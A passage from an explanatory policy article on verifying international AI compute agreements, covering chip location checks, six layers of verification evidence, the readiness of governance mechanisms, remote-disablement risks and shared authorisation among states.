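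Location checks also conflict with network isolation, a security measure that O'Gara and colleagues note many leading developers want. A landmark server can't test a chip that is cut off from outside networks. Offline licences would still work in an isolated data centre, but they wouldn't show that the chip was still there. The exporting country would have to rely on visits or make an exception to the isolation for location checks.

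Reliable checks could also benefit buyers. If smugglers move chips through a third country, the United States might restrict sales to that whole country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that proof of the chips' location could let manufacturers keep selling there.

### A treaty between rivals

In a treaty between rivals, each state controls the chips on its own territory and could order companies, guards and technicians to help it cheat. While both states remain in the treaty, they mainly need proof of past use. Signed usage counts would need support from tamper-evident enclosures, inspections, production oversight and a registry. Aarne and Petrie stress that the registry must show who controls each device, because other states can't retaliate without knowing who is responsible.

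Ansari finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty are also the least developed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware.

How hard a treaty is to verify may depend partly on what it limits. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites using familiar methods. Checking a cap on the operations in each training run without revealing any code would require equipment that nobody has finished developing. States that want an agreement soon would do better to start with limits that inspectors can already check.

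Whether a treaty also has to prevent future use depends on how quickly the other side could respond to a withdrawal. If both states have similar numbers of chips and can resume training within a week, neither gains much by leaving first. If one has dismantled its data centres and the other has only promised to leave 100,000 chips idle, the second could gain a large lead by withdrawing. The first would have good reason to insist on chips that disable themselves.

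### Six layers of verification

Verifiers can draw confidence from more than the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from RAND, proposes six "largely independent" layers of evidence. It covers the use of thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Must the verifier trust the accelerator? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Protected records of the chip's activity | Yes | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
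| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with declared work | No, but it must trust the tap | Analysts can't yet confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Power readings, combined with partial repeats of declared work | No, but it must trust the sensors and the computers that analyse them | Developers might design code and data to deceive the repeats |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
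| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | No | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and computer access | No | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Only the layer inside the chip requires trust in the accelerator. The others are therefore especially useful for chips that manufacturers have already sold.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully, and that several would reinforce each other. How much they do so depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the failures are independent, three layers all miss it 2.7% of the time, and six all miss it 0.07% of the time. If there is instead a 10% chance of a common failure that defeats every layer, and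 each layer's overall chance of missing a violation is still 30%, three layers all miss it 11% of the time, and six all miss it 10% of the time.

Some of the proposed layers could fail for the same reason. Verifiers may use the same secure computers to analyse data from network taps and physical sensors, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so a state that staffed a secret project only with loyalists would weaken both. There may be closer to four independent sources of evidence than six: the chip, the external devices, the staff and foreign intelligence.

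The layers that rely on people work best against attacks that take a lot of labor. Removing the caps from 50,000 chips in six months would take about 400 people if each chip took eight hours. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the project, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. For a factory compromise that required only ten people, the chance would be 5%. Reports from staff therefore complement tamper-evident enclosures in detecting chip-by-chip attacks, but they have much the same weakness against class breaks.

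### What is ready now

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI compute. Counting each by its most developed version in his summary gives the following totals.

| Readiness | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | 8 | Cloud records, workload classification, power monitoring, trade data, inspections, cloud access controls, export controls, reporting-based licences |
| Near term | 5 | Customer identity checks, software location checks, commercial attestation, external limits on cluster size, controls on chipmaking equipment |
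| Needs research and development | 6 | On-chip counting, attestation of workloads, proofs of how a model was trained, guarantee processors, off-switches, remote disablement |
| Speculative | 1 | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

None of the eight usable mechanisms is a new control built into the chip. Ansari assigned the ratings himself from published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret or proprietary projects could be further ahead.

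Other assessments broadly agree. A report by O'Gara and colleagues, from an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists unsolved problems for every mechanism it examines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, concludes that an owner could probably get around the chip-based and external-device layers until researchers make substantial progress. It predicts that staff-based methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

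Delay could make the chip-based controls harder to introduce. Only a few companies can make leading accelerators today, so a small number of governments can require design changes. Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. If development takes as long as CNAS estimates and wide deployment takes four more years, work that began when he published in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034.

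The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a three-year public programme, costing around $30 million, to build a mature prototype of a guarantee processor and its enclosure. That is 2% of the price of the 50,000 chips in the attack example. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the $30 million is an advocate's estimate, and it excludes the cost of industrial production.

### Backdoors and remote control

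Any channel that can stop a chip is also a target for attackers, who might use it to license smuggled chips or to halt honest owners' chips. In 2025, China's regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and Nvidia publicly rejected the idea of built-in kill switches.

One reply is to separate evidence from control. A chip that signs a compute total for its owner to pass on doesn't have to accept commands from the recipient. A regulator or rival state that objects to the total can respond through courts, sanctions or diplomacy. This is enough for most domestic rules and for a treaty that relies on deterrence, but not for an export control that has to stop a smuggled chip from working.

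Collecting only limited evidence also addresses part of the privacy objection. IFP compares verification hardware to a car's odometer, which lets a seller prove how far a car has travelled. An odometer doesn't record where the car went, and a signed operation count need not reveal a developer's data or code. The rules can also apply to only a small share of chips, since high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

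Publishing the design would let owners look for hidden commands themselves. Aarne and Petrie favour this but consider it insufficient. They point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though outsiders could study both. They therefore suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and require a reason for every choice. This process would be especially valuable for enclosures, which are harder to verify formally than code or circuits.

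If states can't work together, each bloc could design the protective enclosures for its rival's accelerators, since it would have a strong reason to make them hard to defeat. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licence check might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Sovereignty and shared authorisation

Even a perfectly secure off-switch gives power to whoever controls it. Ansari warns that remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage that importing countries would resist. Nuclear inspections are different because the IAEA can report a violation but cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

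The usual proposal is to require several governments to approve licences. If each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of refusing a justified renewal, requiring all five to approve would block 41% of these renewals, while requiring only three would block fewer than 1%. But under the three-vote rule, three allied governments could halt the chips of the other two.

Chips could instead keep running unless a large majority voted to stop them. That would protect the minority better, but a violator would need only a few allies to avoid being shut down. No voting rule can both protect a state from its rivals and guarantee that those rivals can stop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with any verification mechanism that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve enforcement.

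Countries can also respond by buying other chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether embedded controls would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip development. If importers switched to suppliers without controls, even a well-designed cap would cover a shrinking share of the world's compute.

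### False confidence

Ansari also worries that proposals that ignore determined attackers will create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. If governments rely on a control too soon, it can increase the harm it is meant to reduce.

Suppose a government allows 100,000 AI chips a year to be sold in a region, and smugglers divert 10% of them, or 10,000. A new location check cuts the rate to 2%, so the government raises the limit to 600,000. Smugglers now get 12,000 chips a year, even though the check works as promised. If someone then found a flaw in the check and the rate returned to 10%, smugglers would get 60,000.

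O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing export controls, and would probably still want several layers of defence. Ansari advises lawmakers to fund research into the unfinished mechanisms rather than pass rules that assume they already work. A government could also pay specialists to attack the location check, and test it on a few thousand exported chips, before allowing sales to grow.
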